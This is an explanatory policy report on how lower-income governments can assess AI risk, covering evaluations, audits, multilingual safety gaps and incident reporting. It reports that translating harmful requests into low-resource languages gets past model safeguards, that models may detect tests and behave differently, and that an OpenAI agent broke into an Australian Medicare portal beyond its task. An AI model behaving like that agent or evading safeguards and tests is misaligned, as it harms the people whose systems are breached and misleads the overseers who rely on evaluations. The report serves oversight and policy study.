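# How Global South governments can assess AI risks and AI progress for themselves

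## What does it mean for a government to assess AI risk for itself?

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and who it would affect. Dickinson (2026) noted in *AI explained*, a summary for the United Nations' news service, that many safety assessments come from the companies developing the technology, and that many developing countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt. The Global South here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, though writers differ on whether to include China, Singapore and the Gulf states. Some prefer "Global Majority", which Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, define by a history of economic marginalisation and racialisation rather than by income.

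Suppose a foreign company offers a health ministry a chatbot for nurses in rural clinics. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms in her own language, and the chatbot suggests what to check and whether to send the patient to hospital. The chatbot runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The company includes the developer's safety report, which lists high marks on medical exam questions in English and a high refusal rate when testers asked for help with weapons. Even if the report is accurate, the ministry cannot base its decision on it, because the report covers neither the nurses' language nor clinics where the nearest hospital is a day away. The developer may also replace the model within the year under the same contract, and the ministry does not yet know who would notice if the chatbot recommended a fatal dose.

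### Two distinctions that people run together

The ministry should worry about both model risk and deployment risk. Model risk comes from what a model is able or inclined to do, such as aiding a cyberattack or deceiving its overseers. The testers' questions about weapons are meant to assess this risk. Deployment risk comes from how a system interacts with the institutions, languages and people where it is used. A model with no dangerous skills can still harm patients if it misunderstands their language.

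Model risks and deployment risks can each be short-term or long-term. Short-term risk is harm from systems available now, while long-term risk is harm from more capable future systems or from effects that build up over years. A good deal of the dispute over priorities wrongly assumes that all model risks lie in the future and all deployment risks in the present. In December 2025 hackers used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, in a series of cyberattacks on Mexican government agencies. They took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). This is a model risk that has already caused harm in a middle-income country. The World Bank also sees a danger that overreliance on AI will slowly weaken critical thinking and learning, a deployment risk that might take a generation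 of pupils or nurses to show.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, found that models already produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It also found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, which matters more as systems gain autonomy.

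These labels are better for sorting causes than events, because a single event can have causes under more than one label. What the hackers could do in Mexico depended on the model's skill and presumably also on the state of the agencies' defences. A government that studied only one of these would have explained only part of the theft.

### Four jobs

For a ministry, assessing AI risk involves four jobs, and a government can do one well and still be unable to do another.

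The usual way to find out what a model can do is an evaluation, a structured test of its capabilities or behaviour. For the chatbot, this covers medical knowledge, but also things the nurses will never ask for, such as whether the model would help a stranger break into the ministry's patient records. How much an outside tester can examine depends on model access, which ranges from ordinary queries to the model's parameters (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) and its developer's records. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the ministry's technicians can run it on their own machines and test it as they like. They are in a weaker position with closed models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed that the law compels some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share,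 and the companies under evaluation largely design the methods.

Tests in the developer's office can't settle the separate question of what the model does in local conditions. Okolo and Raji argue that systems trained on data from Western settings often fail to account for the conditions, infrastructure and practices of the regions that import them. Misuse also takes local forms. The UN panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile money platforms in a local language, which a safeguard built around other countries' frauds may miss. Institutions matter as much as language. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and has saved thousands of patients from preventable blindness, but it did so alongside an existing care network that made sure they received follow-up treatment. In a district without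 eye doctors, the same software would presumably produce diagnoses and little else. A government can examine how a system works in local conditions through an audit, which is an independent examination of one particular AI system in or near use, covering its data, outputs or effects, with documented findings. An audit of the chatbot might follow a few hundred consultations to find out what happened to the patients.

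A ministry also needs to consider where the technology is heading, because a contract signed today will cover models that do not exist yet. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, a three-year contract would span five to nine doublings. That pace may not hold, and a trend in software work may be a poor guide to progress in nursing. Even so, an assessment made at signature will go out of date during the contract, and the ministry needs some idea of how fast.

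When something goes wrong, someone must establish which version of the model was running, what the nurse typed, what the model returned, and whether the same failure has occurred elsewhere. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases of AI incidents, and providers of high-risk systems on the European Union market will have to report serious ones. Neither the databases nor the reporting rules help with an incident that nobody recorded. Open-weight models are convenient for testing, but they make incidents harder to investigate. Their developers cannot see how people use the models they download, so a ministry that runs one itself has only its own logs to consult.

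### Three levels of independence

In each of these jobs, a government can just understand the evidence others produce, also check it, or produce its own. Each level takes far more resources than the one before. Understanding evidence takes a few people who can read a technical report critically. Checking it also takes time and some access to the model. Producing it also takes new test material, local data, computing power and sometimes the legal authority to demand records. For the health ministry, the levels look roughly like this:

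| Job | Understanding others' evidence | Checking it | Producing one's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Read the developer's safety report and spot the missing tests | Repeat a sample of the published tests on the same model | Design new tests and run them with deeper access |
| What it does in local conditions | Read trials from countries with similar clinics and languages | Have local nurses try the tasks that the vendor claims the chatbot handles | Audit a pilot and follow patients' outcomes |
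| Where the technology is heading | Follow published trends and forecasts | Compare past forecasts with what happened; rework a trend from its data | Run a fixed set of nationally important tasks on each new model |
| What happened when something went wrong | Learn from incident databases and foreign investigations | Compare the vendor's account with the logs | Run a reporting channel and investigate with power to obtain records |

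The levels apply to individual assessment tasks, not to whole countries. A health ministry that could never examine a frontier model's parameters may still be better placed than anyone else to find out how its own nurses use a chatbot.

This is the main reason few countries need the right-hand column in every row. Many of a model's capabilities are the same everywhere. A model that can find flaws in a web browser in London can also find them in Lusaka, so a sound result from one city is good evidence in the other. A finding about triage advice in Quechua or Hausa does not carry over in this way, and if the governments concerned do not produce it, quite possibly nobody will. Scarce staff therefore do more good by studying local conditions and incidents than by repeating, with less access, what a better-equipped laboratory has already done.

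Cost supports the same conclusion. Testers are moving from question-and-answer quizzes to environments where a model has to carry out a task, because models now score almost perfectly on many quizzes. These environments cost more to build, and few organisations have invested enough to create them, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. For AI policy more broadly, World Bank economists distinguish between adopting existing tools, adapting them to local needs and building frontier models, and they judge the last of these unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. But they still want governments to test and evaluate what they buy. They are writing about building and buying AI rather than assessing its risks, but the same division of effort fits both.

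The UN panel warns that countries without their own AI infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing the chance to shape emerging standards and to retain talent. A government that only reads other people's reports has no say in what they test. It also has trouble telling careful reports from careless ones, a skill that probably comes from having run some tests. These are good reasons for every government to be able to check the claims behind its more consequential purchases and to produce original evidence on at least one topic, but weaker reasons for each to found a full AI safety institute. Such an institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and develops methods for doing so, though some now use other names. The panel mentions regional institutes alongside national ones as a way to build capacity.

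### The size of the gap

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judges in its preliminary report that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or to take a meaningful part in governing them. The United Nations (2026) released the report, the broadest recent statement on where governments stand, on 1 July 2026 and remarked that governments are making decisions about AI from conflicting evidence that does not necessarily reflect local realities. The panel gives no number for "most" in its summary, so its claim is better read as the considered opinion of 40 specialists than as a measurement.

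Rich countries can also lack the ability to assess a frontier model, and one with no AI laboratories of its own may rely on the same developers' reports as a poor country. Rich countries do have an advantage in the row on local conditions because, as the panel also found, evidence on the effects of AI comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. A ministry in such a setting can often use an existing study that fits its conditions, while the health ministry with the nurses' chatbot usually cannot.

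Computing power is more concentrated than expertise. Dickinson reported that the United States holds about three-quarters of the computing power behind the world's leading AI supercomputers and China holds about 15 percent. The panel's underlying figures, for 2025, put the rest of the world's share at 10 percent. They cover the 500 largest known public and private clusters, so they exclude secret ones. Model building is similarly concentrated. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and those everywhere else produced 13. Private firms produced 91 percent of the total.

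These shares measure who can build frontier models, and only indirectly who can assess them. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one, and a government with a modest budget can query a closed model or rent machines to run an open-weight one. But because development is concentrated, private firms in two countries hold most of the training data and unpublished test results, and make most of the decisions about safeguards and release. Governments elsewhere see this information on those firms' terms.

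The best-known figures on incident response come from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. High-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, while six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the profession's global association. The comparison counts teams in the first group but countries in the second. In November 2026, ahead of a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited the report but said that high-income countries have 500 teams and low-income countries only six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story. Six is not the number of teams in low-income countries, because a country can have several teams and a team can work without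 joining FIRST.

The figures are also older than they look, because the Bank took them from de Salins and Collett's June 2024 note, *Digital First Responders*. FIRST has grown since then, and its membership passed 820 teams in more than 110 countries during 2025, according to SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026).

Other counts also show a wide gap, though a less startling one. Using FIRST's figures for 2024, the World Bank (2025) reported at least one operational team in only 5 of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and 10 of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa, which leaves about two-thirds of the countries in those regions with none. World Bank experts put the share of low-income countries with a fully functional team at 20 percent, according to Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience* (DPI stands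 for digital public infrastructure). These are all computer security teams, which handle thefts like the one in Mexico. Their absence is serious, but none of the counts covers anyone whose job would be to investigate a chatbot that recommended a fatal dose.

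## Why not rely on assessments made elsewhere?

For the gravest risks, relying on other people's tests makes sense. How much a frontier model can help someone break into a bank or grow a dangerous virus hardly depends on where that person lives, and many of the targets are the same everywhere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that, within a few weeks of testing in 2026, new models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. A model also turned publicly known flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into reliable attacks, and a government that uses Linux does not need its own laboratory to learn of that risk.

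Tests of this kind are expensive to build and go out of date quickly. CyberGym, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), has 1,507 tasks that require a model to reproduce known flaws in real software. According to the panel, the leading score rose from 22.6 percent to 83.1 percent in about a year. A ministry that spent that year building a similar test would have finished with one that was already becoming too easy. Tests of biological skill need even rarer specialists, and the test material can be dangerous.

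A second test of the same thing also adds little. Suppose an institute abroad gives a model 1,000 attempts at a task and it succeeds in 200. The margin of error from chance alone is about 2.5 percentage points either side of 20 percent. If another government pays for 100 more attempts, the margin shrinks to about 2.4 points. An inexperienced team could even mislead its government. If it gives the model poor tools or instructions, the model will fail at tasks it could have done, and the government may underestimate what the model can do. Many small countries already rely on larger regulators' reviews of medicines and aircraft, and AI safety institutes have begun to share their work through joint tests. On this view, a poor country should read the reports from abroad and spend its money on fixing its computers.

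That is sound advice about what a model can do. But a government also needs to know how much harm will result in its own country, and it cannot learn that by testing the model.

### One model, two outcomes

The harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage from each success. Testing the model mainly helps estimate the share that succeed, and it provides only part of the information needed for that estimate.

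In a hypothetical example, attackers use the same model to make 1,000 attempts in each of two countries. In the first, organisations install software fixes soon after release, and 2 percent of attempts succeed, causing 20 incidents. In the second, organisations install fixes slowly, and 8 percent succeed, causing 80 incidents. A laboratory would give the model one score for both countries, and that score would not explain the 60 extra incidents.

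If a new model doubles the success rate in both countries, the first will have 20 more incidents and the second 80 more. A foreign report that the new model is twice as effective would help both governments, but each would need to know its own starting rate to calculate the number of incidents. The rate also might not double in both countries. The attacks on Linux started from flaws that were already public, so they presumably threatened organisations that had not yet installed the fixes far more than those that had. A model that improves mainly at this kind of attack will widen the gap between the two countries.

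The real gap is unknown. The UN panel judges the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse because of its limited resilience, limited capacity to contain damage and reliance on foreign software, but it gives no success rates by country. Slow patching may become more dangerous. In 2025, developers of the Firefox browser fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026, with the help of advanced models, they fixed 423. Each fix protects only the people who install it, and a published fix can also help attackers find the bug.

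Outcomes vary outside security as well. The panel cites a relative fall of about 15 percent in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Differences between the studies may partly explain the contrast, but a labour ministry in Dhaka or Lima would be unwise to use either result as its forecast.

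Health evidence is more mixed, and partly encouraging. Studies in Kenya found better outcomes when clinical staff had AI support in English. In Rwanda, health workers responded well to a similar tool that translates into and out of Kinyarwanda. Rwanda can reasonably treat the Kenyan results as a reason to try such support. But the Kenyan staff did not depend on machine translation, so those studies did not measure the errors it might add. The panel concludes that evaluations should cover the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone.

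### How accuracy changes with language

The panel reports machine translation errors in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Smallpox became syphilis, gonorrhoea became diabetes, and patients who had received intravenous antibiotics were told they had received intravenous insecticides.

These examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025). ("Low-resourced" languages have little digital text for a system to learn from.) The researchers used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic. Half came from World Health Organization material for the public and half from the discharge summaries of a hospital in Boston. Native speakers rated the translations, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their ratings. Across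 the two languages, the translations did not preserve the meaning of 46.6 percent of the sentences from doctors to patients and 38.5 percent of the general health information. In Amharic, Google Translate turned advice to "wean down" a medication into advice to cut off breasts.

Those percentages do not show how often Google Translate fails in a clinic. To collect many kinds of error, the team translated sentences into each language and back, then sampled across the whole range from close matches to badly distorted ones. This probably brought in more bad translations than a random sample would. A Boston discharge summary also differs from what a nurse in Asmara would write. The panel uses the example in a passage about generative AI, but the study tested a translation tool rather than a chatbot.

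However, a test can establish that a dangerous fault exists without using a random sample. Google Translate made the insecticide error consistently. Nigatu and colleagues tried having a language model reword the English first and translating through Arabic, but neither fixed it.

Machine translation tools do much better in some languages than in others. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that Google Translate and ChatGPT-4 each accurately translated at least 90 percent of sentences in discharge instructions into Spanish and Chinese, but did less well in Russian. In a small check at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, Jue found that Google Translate and ChatGPT both produced nonsensical phrases and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. Newer models may well do better in these three languages, but somebody would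 have to test each language again, because a health ministry could not learn this from another good result in Spanish.

### How safeguards change with language

A model's refusals are also less reliable in some languages than in others. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little digital text. Translation raised the rate at which the requests got past a leading model's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Developers have since done more safety training in other languages, so that figure should not be applied to current models.

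A newer and smaller test suggests that some of the gap remains. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, using the same 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3 percent) in the other languages, with rates from 6.7 percent in Tagalog to 10.7 percent in Swahili and Bengali. With only 75 requests, the true English rate could still be as high as about 4 percent. Software translated the requests and judged the answers, and no native speaker checked the judgements. The gap deserves attention, but a ministry should not assume that the 9.3 percent rate applies to AI models in general.

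The largest of the recent tests, *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), covers South Asia. It uses 500 prompts on topics such as caste, religion, health and politics, which native speakers translated into 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Nepali and Urdu. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, to detect models that refuse too often. Ten models produced 60,000 responses, and another model, GPT-4o, classified 18.7 percent as unsafe and 18.4 percent as refusals. Two small open-weight models, Qwen1.5-7B and Mistral-7B, had the worst results, with unsafe rates of 49.5 and 45.5 percent. Models of that size are among the cheapest for a government to run on its own machines.

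Ministers are most likely to hear that safety labels agreed across languages for only 12.8 percent of prompts, which sounds worse than it is. A harmless answer in Tamil and a refusal in Urdu count as disagreement, although neither hurts anyone. The judge also makes mistakes. Its agreement with human reviewers on a sample of 3,000 responses was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If a model behaved identically in all 12 languages and the judge chose the right label nine times in ten, with random errors, all 12 labels would match for only about 28 percent of prompts. The test gives good evidence that models behave unevenly across these languages, but weaker evidence of how unevenly. It also covers models that their developers have since replaced, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o Mini.

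One possible reason models fail to refuse harmful prompts in some languages is that their internal refusal signal is weaker than in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured this signal for harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of language and model, it was less than 10 percent of the signal found in English. The models seemed to register what the prompts meant without connecting that meaning to a refusal. A weak signal is not itself a harmful answer, so this result helps explain failures but does not show how often they happen.

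Companies can add a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers, and the developer of one such filter says it covers 119 languages. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that developers train such filters largely on machine translations of English safety data. A filter trained this way could miss a local fraud like the mobile money scam in East Africa, and poor translation would add further errors.

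*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, found that safeguards are considerably weaker in languages with few digital resources. It also describes an earlier test by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri in which requiring answers in a rigid data format led to more refusals but did not stop attackers from getting round the safeguards. The high English refusal rate in the chatbot company's safety report is doubtful evidence for the ministry, because it comes from the wrong language and refusals alone do not prove that safeguards work.

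### What developers know and governments do not

Even when evidence from elsewhere would apply locally, a government may be unable to get or check it, because developers hold most of it and do much of the assessment themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model, contains the company's own assessment that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties", where alignment means that a model acts as its developers intend. Such documents can be detailed and candid, and nobody else has as much access to the models as their developers. But a reader abroad can't tell which tests the company chose not to run or report.

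The comparison with medicines and aircraft fails here. A small country that accepts a foreign regulator's approval of a drug relies on an independent body with legal power to demand data from the manufacturer. The UN panel found that assurance of AI safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill. Some companies restrict models that cross a danger threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves, without outside verification.

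Two technical problems further weaken the case for relying on assessments made elsewhere. Models can memorise public test questions during training, so testers increasingly keep their questions private, which makes scores more meaningful but harder for outsiders to check. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so a second laboratory that repeats the test could get the same falsely reassuring result.

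Timing matters as much as content. In 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November:

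| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
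| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff see the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office learn of the breach |

The government therefore heard about the break-in almost 12 weeks after it happened and about four weeks after OpenAI recorded it. The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the government could not have known that in July, and a more harmful breach could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

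The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported Kwon as saying that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that this had allowed it to alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. This is a large improvement, but it still depends on the company's own monitoring and choices.

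Australia is a rich country outside the two leading AI states, with a capable signals intelligence agency and its own AI safety institute, but it still depended on the developer. It also caused part of the delay, since the institute first heard nine days after the email. A poorer government with no staff to check the inbox would presumably have taken longer.

A safety report on a public model would not have warned Australia, because the agent was not public and Services Australia had not bought it. Other governments could not have learned much from Australia in time. On 18 September, the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, but a government that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its systems are unaffected or OpenAI's search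 is incomplete. Australia is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

### What a government can safely borrow

Evidence that a model is dangerous applies across countries more reliably than evidence that it is safe. If competent testers anywhere get a model to break into a common server program, the ability exists, and every government that runs the program should act on the result. A failed attempt is less conclusive, because the testers may have used weak methods, the model may have detected the test, or the safeguards may fail in a different language. Similarly, a developer's report that its own model is dangerous deserves more trust than a report that it is safe. A finding of safety is worth relying on when an independent body has reached it with its own methods, on the same version of the model and with the same safeguards switched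 on.

Trials from other countries can help a government decide what to try and what to look for. It can base a decision on them only to the extent that the language, staff and services around the system match its own. These trials can't provide error rates for a language nobody tested, the success rate of attacks on the government's own agencies, the effects on its own patients and workers, or a record of what has already gone wrong in its own systems. The developer may hold part of that record, as OpenAI did in Australia.

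For the nurses' chatbot, the health ministry can rely on independent tests of the underlying model's hacking skills. It should give little weight to the refusal rate in English, and have nurses and doctors check a sample of answers in the language the clinics use before any patient depends on them. The contract can set a deadline for reporting incidents, but it binds only the vendor. If an AI agent comes from a company that has no contract with the ministry, the law needs to require incident reports, and someone needs to read the inbox for them every day.

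## Which risks should a government study first?

Even a government that borrows every finding it safely can will have more questions left than its staff can answer. A unit of five analysts, for example, could not do a good job of examining a new welfare system, tracing a wave of phone fraud and keeping up with research on runaway AI in the same year. Writers on AI in the Global South disagree about where such a unit should begin. Some would start with systems already in use and some with frontier models, while others think it is a mistake to choose between them.

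### Starting with systems in use

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) makes a clear case for putting deployment risks first. Liz Orembo works for Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and serves on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She argues that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still cause harm, because the evaluations test the model, but harm also depends on the institutions that use it. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of borrowing, digital identity schemes that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal.

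A street trader who earns her living in cash may have no payslips or bank statements. A lender's software that counts missing records as a sign of risk may then reject her loan application, even though it is working as designed. The lender's regulator would not find this problem by testing whether the underlying model can deceive people or help build a weapon.

Orembo also argues that many safety measures assume strong institutions. A transparency report does some good where journalists read it, a regulator investigates and a court can order a remedy, but it can have no effect where these institutions are weak. This helps explain why a fault that is a nuisance in one country can ruin people in another. Apart from the medical mistranslations that the UN panel reported, Orembo gives types of harm rather than measured cases. Her article is a good reason for a government to look for these harms,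 but it doesn't show how common they are. She also calls frontier dangers legitimate concerns that deserve serious attention.

Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, was more critical, saying that AI safety discussions had focused disproportionately on speculative existential risks and played down present harms. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) adds that rules for frontier models can miss such harms because some apply only above a set amount of computing power. A system that recognises faces for the police, or refuses someone a service because it can't match her fingerprints, may fall far below that threshold.

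A government can start with systems already in use and still consider the long term. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) examines how automating more of government policy and strategy will affect people who hardly appear in data or in the formal economy.

### Starting with frontier models

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, made an early case for Global South governments to concern themselves with highly capable misaligned AI, meaning very advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human values. Their argument was about influence rather than vulnerability. They thought that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could help determine whether such systems appear at all, in four ways:

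- The countries may host supercomputers or data centres that developers use for training.
- Their workers may supply the human ratings that steer a model's behaviour.
- Local developers may adapt open-weight models into more dangerous ones.
- Their governments can shape international rules, as they did on climate change and drug patents.

This gives a country with large data centres a direct reason to understand frontier models. A small country without them has a weaker reason, based mostly on its vote and its allies.

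In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) warned that many countries might face the risks early because their institutions and infrastructure are less able to withstand the rapid spread of new capabilities. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes a similar point about states that adopt AI built elsewhere. It adds that well-governed states are also exposed, because they share data flows, infrastructure and supply chains with everyone else.

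The attacks on Mexico support part of this. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* cites research by Check Point, a security company, on an attack against nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker gave tasks to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and left them to work out the steps. The attack compromised about 400 million records. This count is broader than the World Bank's figure for taxpayers because it includes patient, vehicle, electoral and civil registry records. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), the case studies in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models included Kenya, Sudan, Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

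None of these sources compares losses in rich and poor countries, so it is harder to say whether frontier models harm poorer countries *more*. The evidence is also mostly about people misusing models. Much less of it is about models escaping human control, which was the main worry of Abungu and colleagues in 2023.

### Treating both as one agenda

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) sorts Africa's AI risks into the three groups used by the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a yearly expert review: malicious use, malfunction and systemic effects. Each group includes both present and future harms. The paper cites *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) to support the view that AI's risks to African communities may be more severe because of existing vulnerabilities and scarce resources.

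Under malicious use, they describe criminals in Ghana who use deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) to pose as relatives in mobile money scams. They also report activists' concerns about facial recognition cameras in Uganda, which the police say helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. Under malfunction, they cite a 2018 test in which commercial face analysis software had an error rate of 0.8 percent for light-skinned men and 34.7 percent for dark-skinned women. The systemic risks they list include the loss of outsourced office work, in which countries such as Kenya and Ghana have invested heavily, as well as electronic waste and data centres' water use.

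The Ghanaian scam, like the attacks on Mexico, combines the two kinds of risk. A model can imitate a voice, but the theft also depends on how mobile money works and how families help one another.

The paper's evidence is uneven, however. It reports about 840 million "cyber threats" in Kenya in the last three months of 2024, a number so large that it presumably includes automated probes as well as serious attacks. Its section headed "loss of control" discusses drones, the hijacking of military technology and extremist groups rather than AI systems that people can't stop. This one agenda gives most of its space to present harms.

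The action plan has five parts:

1. Ground AI policy in human rights, with particular protection for the people most vulnerable to economic and social harm.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute to test locally developed models and seek the computing power to evaluate frontier ones.
3. Teach the public, students and policymakers about AI and its risks.
4. Build an early warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
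5. Hold an annual African Union forum, with an initial mandate of at least ten years, that also publishes a yearly report on risks and incidents.

Each part could help, but the plan has no budget and no order of priority. That is a serious gap because many governments would start from almost nothing. Of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI, only 11 showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability. Data collection ran from November 2021 to November 2023, so some countries have probably started work in this area since then.

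India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, takes a similar position in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. He praises tests for dangerous capabilities and links AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness.

### What governments asked for in Geneva

Orembo wrote her article after the safety session of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the session, suggests that the Global South's speeches were mostly about something other than prioritizing deployment risks, though they could easily be read as supporting that.

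Pakistan's delegate objected that a few states and firms too often set the standards for trustworthy AI. The delegate said a nation "cannot trust what it cannot assess" and asked for shared tools and pooled expertise so that developing countries could check safety claims themselves. Costa Rica's minister, who co-chaired the session, argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks and languages get tested. She proposed that before the 2027 dialogue, governments agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and multilingual test methods.

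South Africa asked for "better coordinated, adaptive, and inclusive governance". Orembo reports that the country also demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. The transcript of South Africa's speech does not include that demand, but part of the speech seems to be missing, so she may well be right.

The three wanted a say in what gets tested and the means to check the results, which they would need for both deployment risks and model risks. None of them said that deployment risks should come first.

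Experts disagreed more sharply over priorities. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, said that people instinctively think of catastrophic risk, but that the most widespread harm is already here because people can no longer tell what is real. The International AI Safety Report's lead writer said that frontier risks "cannot be dismissed as speculative concerns", given the evidence from laboratories and real incidents, but added that the broad effects on work and society might prove the most significant risks and are the least understood.

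### Does frontier work crowd out work on present harms?

Neither Okolo nor Orembo gives budgets or staff numbers, so we can't tell from their articles whether frontier work has taken money from work on present harms. For many governments it can't have taken much, because a government that does no AI safety work has no frontier spending to redirect. If Britain spent less on testing frontier models, the savings probably wouldn't pay for an audit of lenders in Lusaka, and Zambia would have fewer test results to use.

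A more plausible loss is officials' attention to other risks. If the international meetings they attend are mainly about bioweapons and deception, they will come home with contacts and methods for those subjects.

A small unit of five analysts has 60 person-months a year to divide between frontier risks and present harms. If three of them work full time on building frontier tests, that takes 36 person-months and leaves 24 for present harms. If one of them instead spends a day a week reading other people's tests, that takes only 2.4 and leaves nearly all of the unit's time for present harms.

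Some skills are also useful for studying both kinds of risk. Someone who can draw a fair sample, write clear test questions and check whether reviewers agree can help test a model's refusals or a clinic's chatbot. At the Geneva session, a member of the UN's scientific panel described a joint exercise in which AI safety institutes used common methods while each country tested different languages. In each language, the same native speakers could judge whether a model gives dangerous help to a hacker or dangerous advice to a nurse. A single reporting desk can also take both kinds of incident.

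The specialists are less interchangeable. A virologist can't easily replace an expert in benefits law, and someone who writes attacks on operating systems may be bad at interviewing rejected welfare applicants. A government can put the work in one place, but it will still have to decide which specialists to hire.

### Would evidence from use come in time?

Complaints, audits and incident reports mostly reveal harm after it has begun. That is often soon enough for credit scoring, where the damage builds up over time and a lender can reverse some decisions, but it may be too late for a new hacking capability.

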